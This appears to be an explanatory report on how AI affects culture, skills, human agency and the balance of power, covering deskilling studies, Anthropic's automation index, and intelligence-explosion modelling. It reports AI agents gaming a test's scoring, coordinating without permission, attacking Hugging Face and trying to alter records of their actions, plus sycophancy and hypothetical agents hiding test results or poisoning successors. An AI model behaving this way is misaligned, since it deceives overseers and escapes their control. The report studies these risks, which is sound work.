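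Whether writing with AI makes people's essays more alike depends on the model. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, 2024) compared essays that people wrote alone, with a basic model, or with a version trained on human feedback to be more helpful. Only the version trained on feedback made the essays more alike, and the similarity came from the text the model contributed. The study involved only 38 writers, but it suggests that developers could avoid some of the loss of diversity by training models differently.

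Writing with AI can also change people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023), roughly 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. These participants argued for that side more often, and in a later survey their opinions had moved toward it.

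None of these experiments measured a national debate, and there is evidence against the strongest version of the worry. Kaggle contestants kept using diverse approaches after AI assistants spread, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt made models' answers more varied.

An institution that treats similar letters as evidence of shared opinion can be misled when people write them with the same AI model. Suppose 500 residents ask the same model to help them write to the council about a bus lane, and it gives most of them an argument about air quality. The council may conclude that air quality is the residents' main concern, when many of them wanted safer streets or shorter journeys and accepted the model's draft.

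AI may also push people apart. Developers train models partly on what users like, and users often like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. An assistant that remembers its user could do this in private for years, with nobody else there to object. Both effects could occur together, with neighbours using the same phrases and arguments while becoming more certain of opposite conclusions. In a working draft, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say it is hard to predict which effect would dominate. They add that earlier fears about online filter bubbles turned out to be overstated, which is a reason for caution here too.

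### Ideas that no longer need human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues take the argument about culture much further. Ideas, customs and beliefs have always needed people to learn them and pass them on. An idea that badly harms the people who hold it therefore tends to limit its own spread, much as a disease does if it kills its hosts too quickly. The Shakers, a Christian group in the United States, required celibacy, so they could grow only through converts and adopted children. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today.

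AI systems can now write texts, choose which texts to recommend, and summarise them for other AI systems. As they do more of this, an idea could spread because AI systems keep selecting and repeating it, even if it is useless or harmful to people. Suppose one system writes news articles, a second ranks them, and a third summarises the highest-ranked articles as material for the first. A style of story that the ranking system favours could take over, even though readers find it dull or distressing and none of the systems was designed to produce this result. Culture could then change faster than people can judge the changes, which could affect what they vote for and what they expect from life.

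The protection that would disappear was never very strong. Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for centuries, and nationalist ideas have led millions of young men to their deaths. Harmful customs can survive if they bring status, or if the people who enforce them aren't the ones who suffer. But such customs depended on parents, soldiers and neighbours taking part. Once enough families refused, a campaign against foot-binding ended it within a few decades in much of China.

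Only the first part of this argument has direct evidence. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) found that academics on YouTube began to use words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often after its release. People therefore seem to be picking up habits from AI even when they speak. These changes in word choice are harmless, however, and the study doesn't show that harmful beliefs spread in the same way.

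There is no comparable evidence that AI systems sustain a culture that goes against people's interests. Models still learn mostly from human writing, and companies choose which models to release partly by what customers will use. Customers' preferences can also select for bad qualities. For example, users' approval helped produce the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew that version within days, partly because users complained and the company depended on them.

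## Skills, dependence and human agency

The users who complained about GPT-4o were exercising human agency, which is people's ability to form their own judgements, act on them and change course. AI can strengthen one of these abilities while weakening another.

How using an AI model affects people's agency depends largely on which part of a task they delegate. Suppose a tenant who speaks little English wants her deposit back. She uses a model to write a firm letter to her landlord, which she couldn't have written alone, so she is better able to act. If she also follows its advice to sue without finding out what her contract says, she has handed over part of the judgement. If she later wants to settle but can't follow the model's legal argument, she will find it hard to change course. An accurate explanation of the contract from the same model could have improved her judgement.

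### From delegation to dependence

Dependence on AI can reinforce itself. People who delegate a task practise it less and get worse at it. They miss more of the AI's mistakes, and delegating more starts to seem sensible. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control rooms, describes part of this problem. Operators of an automated plant mostly watch it but have to take over when something goes wrong, so they face the hardest situations with little practice.

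In the last step of the loop, losing skill gives people more reason to trust the tool. Suppose an official in the benefits office gets 4% of claims wrong when she decides them alone, and her AI tool gets 5% wrong. She catches four in five of the tool's mistakes, so together they get 1% wrong. After years of reviewing drafts, she would get 10% wrong alone, and she catches only two in five of the tool's mistakes, so their combined error rate has tripled to 3%. The tool still gets 5% wrong, but her own error rate has gone from slightly lower than the tool's to twice as high, so she has more reason to trust it.

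### Finding polyps without AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years of experience.

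Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations when they used AI. A hospital that compared examinations with and without AI in the same months would have concluded that AI added almost three percentage points, and might have decided to use it more. But the doctors had done at least as well before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in this way.

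It is hard to believe that three months was enough for doctors to lose a skill they had practised for decades. They may just have paid less attention on days without AI, which is roughly how Budzyń and colleagues interpret the result. The workload also rose, from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. The fall in detection remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the study could not rule out an effect of the extra work or of other differences between patients. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

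A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

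| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The rate after AI did not differ significantly from the rate before it in either Norwegian group. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish effect could therefore be a temporary lapse that ends once people no longer expect help.

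The Norwegian result provides limited reassurance because the trial could have missed a substantial loss. Its 95% interval for the experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

A three-year Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues is closer to the Polish design, because only half the examination rooms had AI. It covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, while those with low rates showed no significant change. However, the experience doctors gained over the three years could have hidden some loss of skill.

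*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues in Poland. The case that AI erodes the skills of experienced professionals is therefore still weak. Budzyń and two of those colleagues later described the study as a way to generate hypotheses.

### Learning with AI

Beginners, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Experiments on skill acquisition can be better controlled, and they show that learning depends heavily on the design of the AI tool.

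In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students different kinds of help while they practised maths. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Another group used a version that gave hints, prepared with teachers, instead of answers. They did 127% better in practice and about as well on the exam as the students without AI.

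Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar effect among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from Anthropic. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, then tested them on it without AI. Those who had used AI for the tasks averaged 50% on the test, compared with 67% for the others, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. Some who asked the AI for explanations still learned well.

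AI can also teach better than ordinary lessons. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Greg Kestin and colleagues, 2025) tested a carefully designed tutor on 194 Harvard physics students, who learned more in less time than they did in class. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI performed better later, though the study included only six doctors.

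These experiments show that good results during practice can hide poor learning, which is a problem for any employer who judges trainees by their output. The experiments measured learning over hours or weeks, so they don't show what happens to someone who uses AI throughout school and a first job.

### Conversations with Claude

Skills are only part of agency. People can also let AI decide what they believe or what matters to them, and *Who's in Charge?* is the first large study of this in real conversations. Its four researchers came from the University of Toronto, the research group ACS and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic would prefer the study to find low rates of this behaviour, while high rates would support the theory in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which two of the researchers co-wrote.

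The researchers examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they used AI models to summarise common patterns and classify the conversations by three kinds of "disempowerment potential": the potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. A case counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or the user handed over decisions in many parts of life.

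Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. At the 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

The rates depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, the most common use.

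The researchers found signs that users had actually, not just potentially, adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their values in 0.018%. Some users sent romantic or family messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Others came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and ended relationships or confronted people because of them. Most of this second group expressed no regret. They are less able to change course because they don't see that anything is wrong.

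In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Approval was below average when users had acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted distorted beliefs. Training a model only on user approval would therefore make it less likely to write messages that people regret, but more likely to support delusions. Anthropic's training does not seem to work quite like that. When the researchers selected the answers scored highest by a model that Anthropic uses during training, disempowering responses became neither much more nor much less common.

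Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers could not say why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started to leave ratings.

The percentages are rough. The researchers checked the AI classifier against human ratings, and more than 95% of its answers were within one level of the human's. But the scale had only four levels, so an error of one level could turn a moderate case into a severe one. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it could not show whether users followed advice after they closed the window, and many people who regret a decision won't return to tell Claude. The counts of actual harm are therefore probably too low. For the same reason, the study provides some evidence about judgement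 and action but very little about whether people could still manage without Claude a year later.

Some may not have been able to. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence on Claude, the user had lost or rejected other people's support.

### When personal dependence becomes a societal risk

Someone who can't write a difficult message without AI has a personal problem. Losing a skill becomes a societal risk when other people need that skill, many who had it lose it in the same period, and replacing them takes years.

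Suppose a region has 100 clinicians and needs 60 who can work unaided during an AI outage. One by one, clinicians lose the ability to work unaided, but patients notice nothing while the AI is working. The region could still cope with an outage after 40 clinicians had lost the ability, but a 41st loss would leave 59, which is too few. The 41st clinician would have done nothing different from the other 40, and no clinic could have seen the problem by looking only at its own staff.

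The region could reach the same point even if nobody's skill declined. Suppose four clinicians retire each year and their replacements have only ever worked with AI. After ten years, 60 of the original clinicians are left, and a year later, 56. Evidence on beginners may therefore matter more to a society than evidence on experienced doctors, because today's beginners will eventually make up the whole profession.

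Ordinary statistics would not reveal the decline, because they record how well clinicians and AI perform together. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately. They argue that a fall in unaided performance is not bad in itself, because doctors who no longer have to search every image for polyps may spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about any polyps they find. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when AI is absent or wrong.

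The same seems right for the region, which does not need 100 clinicians who can work unaided and shouldn't give up a useful tool to keep them. AI raised adenoma detection across the US veterans' health network, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, though the researchers could not tell whether fewer patients will develop cancer. About three-quarters of the doctors they surveyed used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much. If the tool saves more lives in normal years than would be lost in an outage, the region should use it and pay to keep about 60 clinicians practised at working without it, plus a margin for illness and holidays.

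### Arithmetic, maps and AI

People have given up many skills without losing control of their lives. Few adults do long division by hand, and many drivers would struggle to cross an unfamiliar city with a paper map. They gained time and got lost less often. *Who's in Charge?* accepts this point, citing sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. It argues that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values.

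Even star navigation proved worth keeping as a backup. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching it in the late 1990s but resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS. The example supports the objection as much as it weakens it, because the navy noticed the gap and could still find people to teach the subject.

AI differs from a calculator mainly in what people can delegate to it. A calculator answers a question its user has chosen, and a driver with a satnav still decides where to go. People can ask AI where they should go, whether their partner is a bad person, or which of 20 policies a ministry should adopt. If they delegate these judgements, they can also lose the skills they need to check the AI's answers. Someone who is bad at arithmetic can still see that 38 times 52 isn't 200, but an official who has never decided a hard case has no similar way to spot a plausible wrong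 answer.

Thinking skills may fade more easily than manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

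The objection still holds for most of what people do with AI today. A programmer who forgets the syntax of a language loses little, like someone who forgets long division, and the Claude study found little disempowerment potential in that kind of work. The objection is much weaker for judgement in medicine, law or government, and for personal decisions where people have no outside measure to check whether they have gone wrong.

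### Deliberate friction

Margaret Mitchell proposes "strategic friction", which keeps people involved at fixed points, partly to maintain their skills. She told CBS News that without these skills, nobody may be able to fix AI agents when something goes wrong. She thinks both AI developers and the organisations that use their products can add this friction.

How well this works depends on what people do at those steps. An official who has to click "approve" on every draft is slowed down but gets no practice. It would be better if she decided some claims herself before seeing the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs like this on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People accepted wrong suggestions less often when they were made to think first, for example by deciding before they saw the AI's suggestion, than when the suggestions were simply explained.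 But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. Companies that compete for users therefore have little reason to add such steps voluntarily, just as they have little reason to remove answers that users enjoy.

Friction also takes up officials' time. Suppose the benefits office handles 20,000 claims a year, and officials need three minutes to review an AI draft or 30 minutes to decide a claim alone. Reviewing every draft takes 1,000 hours. If officials decide one claim in ten themselves before comparing their answer with the draft, the total doubles to 2,000 hours, still only a fifth of the 10,000 hours they would need without AI. The comparisons give the office a regular measure of its officials' skill and the tool's errors.

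Nobody knows how much unaided practice people need to keep their skills. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off, but the Polish doctors already had something similar. They did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI did cause that fall, simply working without it some of the time does not protect people's skills, perhaps because nobody tells doctors about the polyps they missed. The Japanese doctors also split their work between rooms with and without AI, but showed no such decline.

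Simulation would avoid some of these difficulties. Doctors could search recorded examinations in which the polyps are already known, get immediate feedback, and leave the AI on for real patients. European endoscopists have begun to set standards for this. Their professional society's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers how doctors should acquire competence and maintain it after they start using AI. Aviation regulators go further and require airline pilots to pass regular simulator checks, so an airline can't save money by letting its pilots' skills lapse.

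## The balance of power between humans and AI systems

A pilot who keeps practising can take over from a faulty autopilot. The balance of power between humans and AI systems depends on whether a whole society could do the same. Four questions help to describe it:

1. Who makes the decisions?
2. Who commands the money and computing power?
3. Who understands what the systems are doing?
4. Who can reverse it?

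The balance of power can shift in one respect without shifting in others. Suppose a pension fund lets an AI system choose its investments. The system makes most of the decisions, but the money still belongs to the members. The trustees understand the general strategy, and they can dismiss the system as long as their staff could run the fund without it. If those staff retire and nobody replaces them, the trustees can no longer do without the system, even though it makes no more decisions than before.

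The ability to reverse an arrangement matters most, because people who have it can recover the rest. But they will use it only if someone understands enough to notice a problem.

When people lose power, other people often gain it. A general whose AI systems obey him alone has taken power from his officers, as in the coups discussed earlier. Humans lose power to AI only if nobody, including the owner, can change what the system does. A citizen who is refused a licence by a ministry's software may not know whether the minister chose the rule or nobody in the ministry can change it, and so whether voting the minister out would help.

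### Seized and delegated control

AI systems could take control against the wishes of the people who run them. This requires a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) and an opportunity to act. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) describes two such opportunities. A system that helps to build its successor could "poison" the successor's development, for example by passing on its own goals. It could also get past the barriers around it and act outside its developer's computers.

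People could also hand over control step by step because delegation pays, as in gradual disempowerment.

| | Seized control | Delegated control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What causes it? | Misaligned AI systems | Savings, convenience and competition |
| Would people object at the time? | Yes, if they noticed | Mostly not |
| How fast could it happen? | Possibly within days | Probably over years |
| What would help most? | Better alignment, monitoring and containment | Rules and reserves of skill that let people take work back |

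The two paths can also combine. A company that delegates most of its research to AI gives a misaligned system more access and keeps fewer people who could notice what the system is doing.

A model-level failure becomes a societal one when it affects something a population depends on and no single organisation can undo it. For example, a research agent might hide test results that would have revealed a fault in a new model. If the developer finds out the next day, it can repeat the tests and retrain the agent. A year later, hospitals, banks and ministries may be running the faulty model, and correcting the same mistake would mean switching the model off and interrupting services people need.

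### How much research Anthropic delegates

Anthropic publishes the strongest current measure of delegation, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). AI "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction.

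More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, where AI would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution without human involvement. A researcher who asks Claude to find out why a training run has slowed down, and then checks its answer, is probably supervising work that Claude leads, although she chose the problem and can reject the result.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal July records and grouping them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the level of automation. If Claude tends to overstate its own contribution, the index will be too high. The separate evaluator would probably share that bias.

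A constant bias would have raised the February figure too, so it can't easily explain the whole increase. But the index counts tasks that have reached AL4, so if many were just below that level in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all past it by August. People outside Anthropic could test the ratings by scoring a sample of tasks themselves. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

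People still supervise AI agents, but automated systems do much of the filtering. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in a month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50. If the automated filters miss a new kind of problem, the human reviewers are unlikely to see it.

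Employees also supervise the agents they direct themselves, and they are running short of attention. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August these agents worked six times as many hours as their users, but spent about 80% of each session waiting for human input. In some teams, reading everything the agents produced could take more than half the working week, according to iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026).

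The waiting shows that people are still involved, and also what a company could gain by removing them. An agent that never had to wait could in principle do five times as much work in the same session, so AI developers have the same incentive to drop oversight that the hammer makers had.

The number of people who understand the work could also decline. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of beginners among Anthropic's new technical staff fell from 27% to 9%. The company was growing and reorganising at the time, so AI may not be the only cause. But if the trend continues, Anthropic could run short of people who can check Claude's work, as in the example of the clinicians.

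These figures show a rapid shift in who does research and makes the smaller decisions within it. They are not evidence that Claude controls Anthropic's money or computers, or that the company could not take the work back. Doing so would probably be expensive, and will become more so if the index rises.

### Many agents acting together

The index describes work that Anthropic chose to delegate, whereas in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents acted without authorisation. The company was testing their hacking skills, with each agent in a separate environment. An investigation by METR and the non-profit Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of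 agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

The agents do not appear to have been trying to gain power. In their recorded reasoning, the most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The incident is therefore weak evidence that AI systems will seek control for its own sake, but much better evidence that they can get around barriers while pursuing an ordinary task and that many agents can coordinate without permission.

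Testing agents one at a time would not reveal this risk. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its environment. A test of a single agent will almost certainly find nothing. If 1,200 agents try independently, there is a 70% chance that at least one succeeds, and it can then tell all the others through a message board. In the real incident, more than 50 agents had posted within a few hours of the first message. One internal model accounted for most of the activity, so the agents probably had similar strengths and habits.

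An investigator, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". That seems fair with regard to containment, because switching agents off does not undo what they have done. A stolen password works until someone changes it, and nobody can take back data an agent has copied elsewhere. According to OpenAI's account, which Greenblatt cites, agents had been using unapproved message boards since May, and the breach of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigation covered almost nothing outside 7–13 July and did not assess how far the breach had spread.

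People also need reliable records to know whether they have contained a breach. Some agents tried to change the records of their own actions. The investigators saw no successful changes to the original transcripts, but a more capable group of agents might leave people without a trustworthy account of what happened.

The cause of the agents' behaviour can remain after the agents have been stopped. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. A full investigation could take weeks or months. If the developer trains its next model in the same way before the investigation ends, that model may learn the same behaviour.

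Chan and colleagues warn that more capable agents might keep running on other people's computers and form networks that are hard to remove. No single company could then switch them off, so the failure would be societal. The known harm in July was limited to a few companies, so it was not a societal failure.

### Could automated research speed itself up?

A three-month investigation is useful if the next model is a year away, but much less useful if three new models arrive before it ends. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, examine whether automated research could make AI development that fast. They describe an intelligence explosion in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce and build still better systems, compressing years of progress into months or less.

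The AI workforce could be very large. The paper estimates that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or pieces of text, per day. If one researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, that is enough for the work of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems.

More researchers do not guarantee accelerating progress, because good ideas become harder to find. In the paper's model of fully automated research, the growth rate of software quality, *A*, is:

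growth rate = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Here *c* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and *β* measures how quickly further improvements get harder. If the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next, and if it is below 1, progress slows down.

Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next two take about 3.4 and 2.6 months, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start. If *λ* were smaller than *β* by the same amount, each doubling would take 31% longer than the last, so the explosion would never begin.

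The data cannot yet rule out that slower outcome. The central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three areas the 90% interval includes values below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power grew quickly, so they may include gains that came from more computers rather than better software. The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data, as well as the time needed for training runs, which can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues conclude that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, although they think newer systems are probably getting close.

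In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after 11 weeks of access to company data and staff. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Some specialists had expected less acceleration, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

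The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it would show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). This is a sensible reason, but the redaction leaves the public unable to check the 80% figure.

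On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI progress doubling in speed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. METR suspects that the company could have reached this conclusion earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed their early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

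An intelligence explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps increasing the pace of research without any growth in staff or computing power. Nobody has shown this, and a doubling of research speed is not enough to show it. METR found that people still direct the research and that most of the speedup comes from using AI as an assistant, but it found no clear bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

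### Three effects on society

If an intelligence explosion did occur, Chan and colleagues expect it to increase the risks to society in three ways.

**AI could advance faster than society can adapt.** AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine. Laws also take time to pass. If a parliament needs two years to pass one while AI advances at ten times today's pace, AI will have made what would now be 20 years of progress by the time the law passes.

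**People could lose oversight and control.** As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and less expertise to fix them. AI systems could help with checking, but nobody yet knows how to make this reliable. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round of improvement would leave less time to verify a model before it helps build the next.

**Checks on power could fail.** Courts, rival companies and foreign states cannot restrain someone who can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre them with advanced AI. A country could turn a small military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. People would then lose power to other people, whereas losing oversight of AI systems could transfer power to the systems themselves.

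All three effects are predictions, and the paper gives reasons they might be milder. AI could surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before it surpasses them in most other fields. New technologies would still need experiments, factories and legal approval. AI could also speed up research on safety, and rivals could preserve some balance by acquiring the same technology.

### Would loyal assistants keep people in charge?

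Perhaps the problem would disappear if everyone had an AI assistant that was aligned with its user. A pension fund member could ask their assistant to examine the fund's accounts. A voter could ask theirs to explain a proposed law and to warn them if they were delegating too much. If developers could make all AI systems this reliable, control by misaligned systems would no longer be a danger. Chan and colleagues similarly want citizens to have AI that can help them detect and contest unlawful uses of the technology.

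Loyal assistants could therefore greatly help people understand things and make decisions, but they would do less to reduce inequality in money and computing power. A company that can run a million assistants gets far more from their loyalty than a tenant who can afford one. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which people still set the direction but a company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Humans would be in charge of AI in that future, but most of them might have little say.

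Loyalty also doesn't prevent a harmful race between users. Suppose two AI developers each spend eight weeks checking a new model before using it in their research. Each asks its AI assistant how to get ahead, and the assistant truthfully replies that cutting the checks to two weeks would save six. If both developers follow this advice, neither gains a lead, and both use less well-tested models. Either developer could stop using its assistant at any time, but that would not end the race.

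A wise assistant might foresee this and suggest an agreement instead. Assistants could make cooperation easier by drafting the terms, negotiating quickly and watching for cheating. There is some evidence that AI can help people agree. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) found that people in the UK discussing divisive political questions preferred group statements written by an AI mediator to those written by human mediators. But those participants were not competing for a market or a military advantage. Assistants good at reaching agreements could also help two hammer makers fix prices at their customers' expense.

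Developers could train assistants to refuse requests that endanger other people. Such an assistant would be safer for society but less loyal to its user. Users might switch to a more obedient one unless a law or an agreement between developers covered every assistant. Developers would also need a way to check that their competitors were complying. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare verification tools before any agreement exists, because an intelligence explosion might leave too little time to develop them.

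## How the effects reinforce or check one another

Most remedies for societal risk use one part of society to correct another. Governments can tax AI companies to replace lost wages, and voters can remove a government that abuses surveillance. A law covering every AI assistant would likewise need a parliament that could still overrule the companies selling them. But AI may weaken the economy, the state and public debate at the same time, leaving each less able to correct the others.

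### How a problem spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which these systems might check one another, such as state regulation of markets and cultural influence on governments, can also spread harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their wealth to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. A company that replaces its workers with AI would have a similar reason to lobby against limits on automation. If it succeeded, it could automate more and use the extra profit for further lobbying.

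People might notice what was happening and still fail to stop it, because they would try to protect their economic position through politics and public opinion while companies used their growing wealth to influence both. This could happen without anyone planning it. AI companies already oppose some regulation to protect future profits, and governments compete over AI for economic and strategic reasons.

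People can break such a loop, as they largely did with the tobacco industry. In 1998 the largest US cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion. But this was 34 years after the US government's first major report on the dangers of smoking, and the states that sued did not depend mainly on tobacco revenue. A state that depended on taxes from AI companies would have more to lose by confronting them.

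### A remedy can shift the burden

Redistribution is the obvious answer to falling wages. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $60,000 a year and keeps $45,000 after tax. AI then takes over her job, and the government taxes the AI companies and pays her $45,000, so she can buy as much as before.

However, the government used to receive $15,000 a year from her, and it now pays her $45,000. She no longer has a taxpayer's leverage over the government, which could even threaten to suspend her payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The state now has to keep the economy working for people when it has less reason to listen to them.

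Other remedies have a similar problem. A government that bans manipulative AI content gains more control over what citizens read and say. Giving voters more direct power over the government would limit that control, but it would also expose the government to any harmful change in what voters believe.

A payment that a minister can cut next month gives the government far more leverage than one that a law guarantees to every adult. Even a legal guarantee can be weak, as when Alaska's governor cut the state's oil dividend. But without any payment the bookkeeper would have neither income nor influence, so the risk of government leverage is a reason to protect payments from politicians rather than withhold them.

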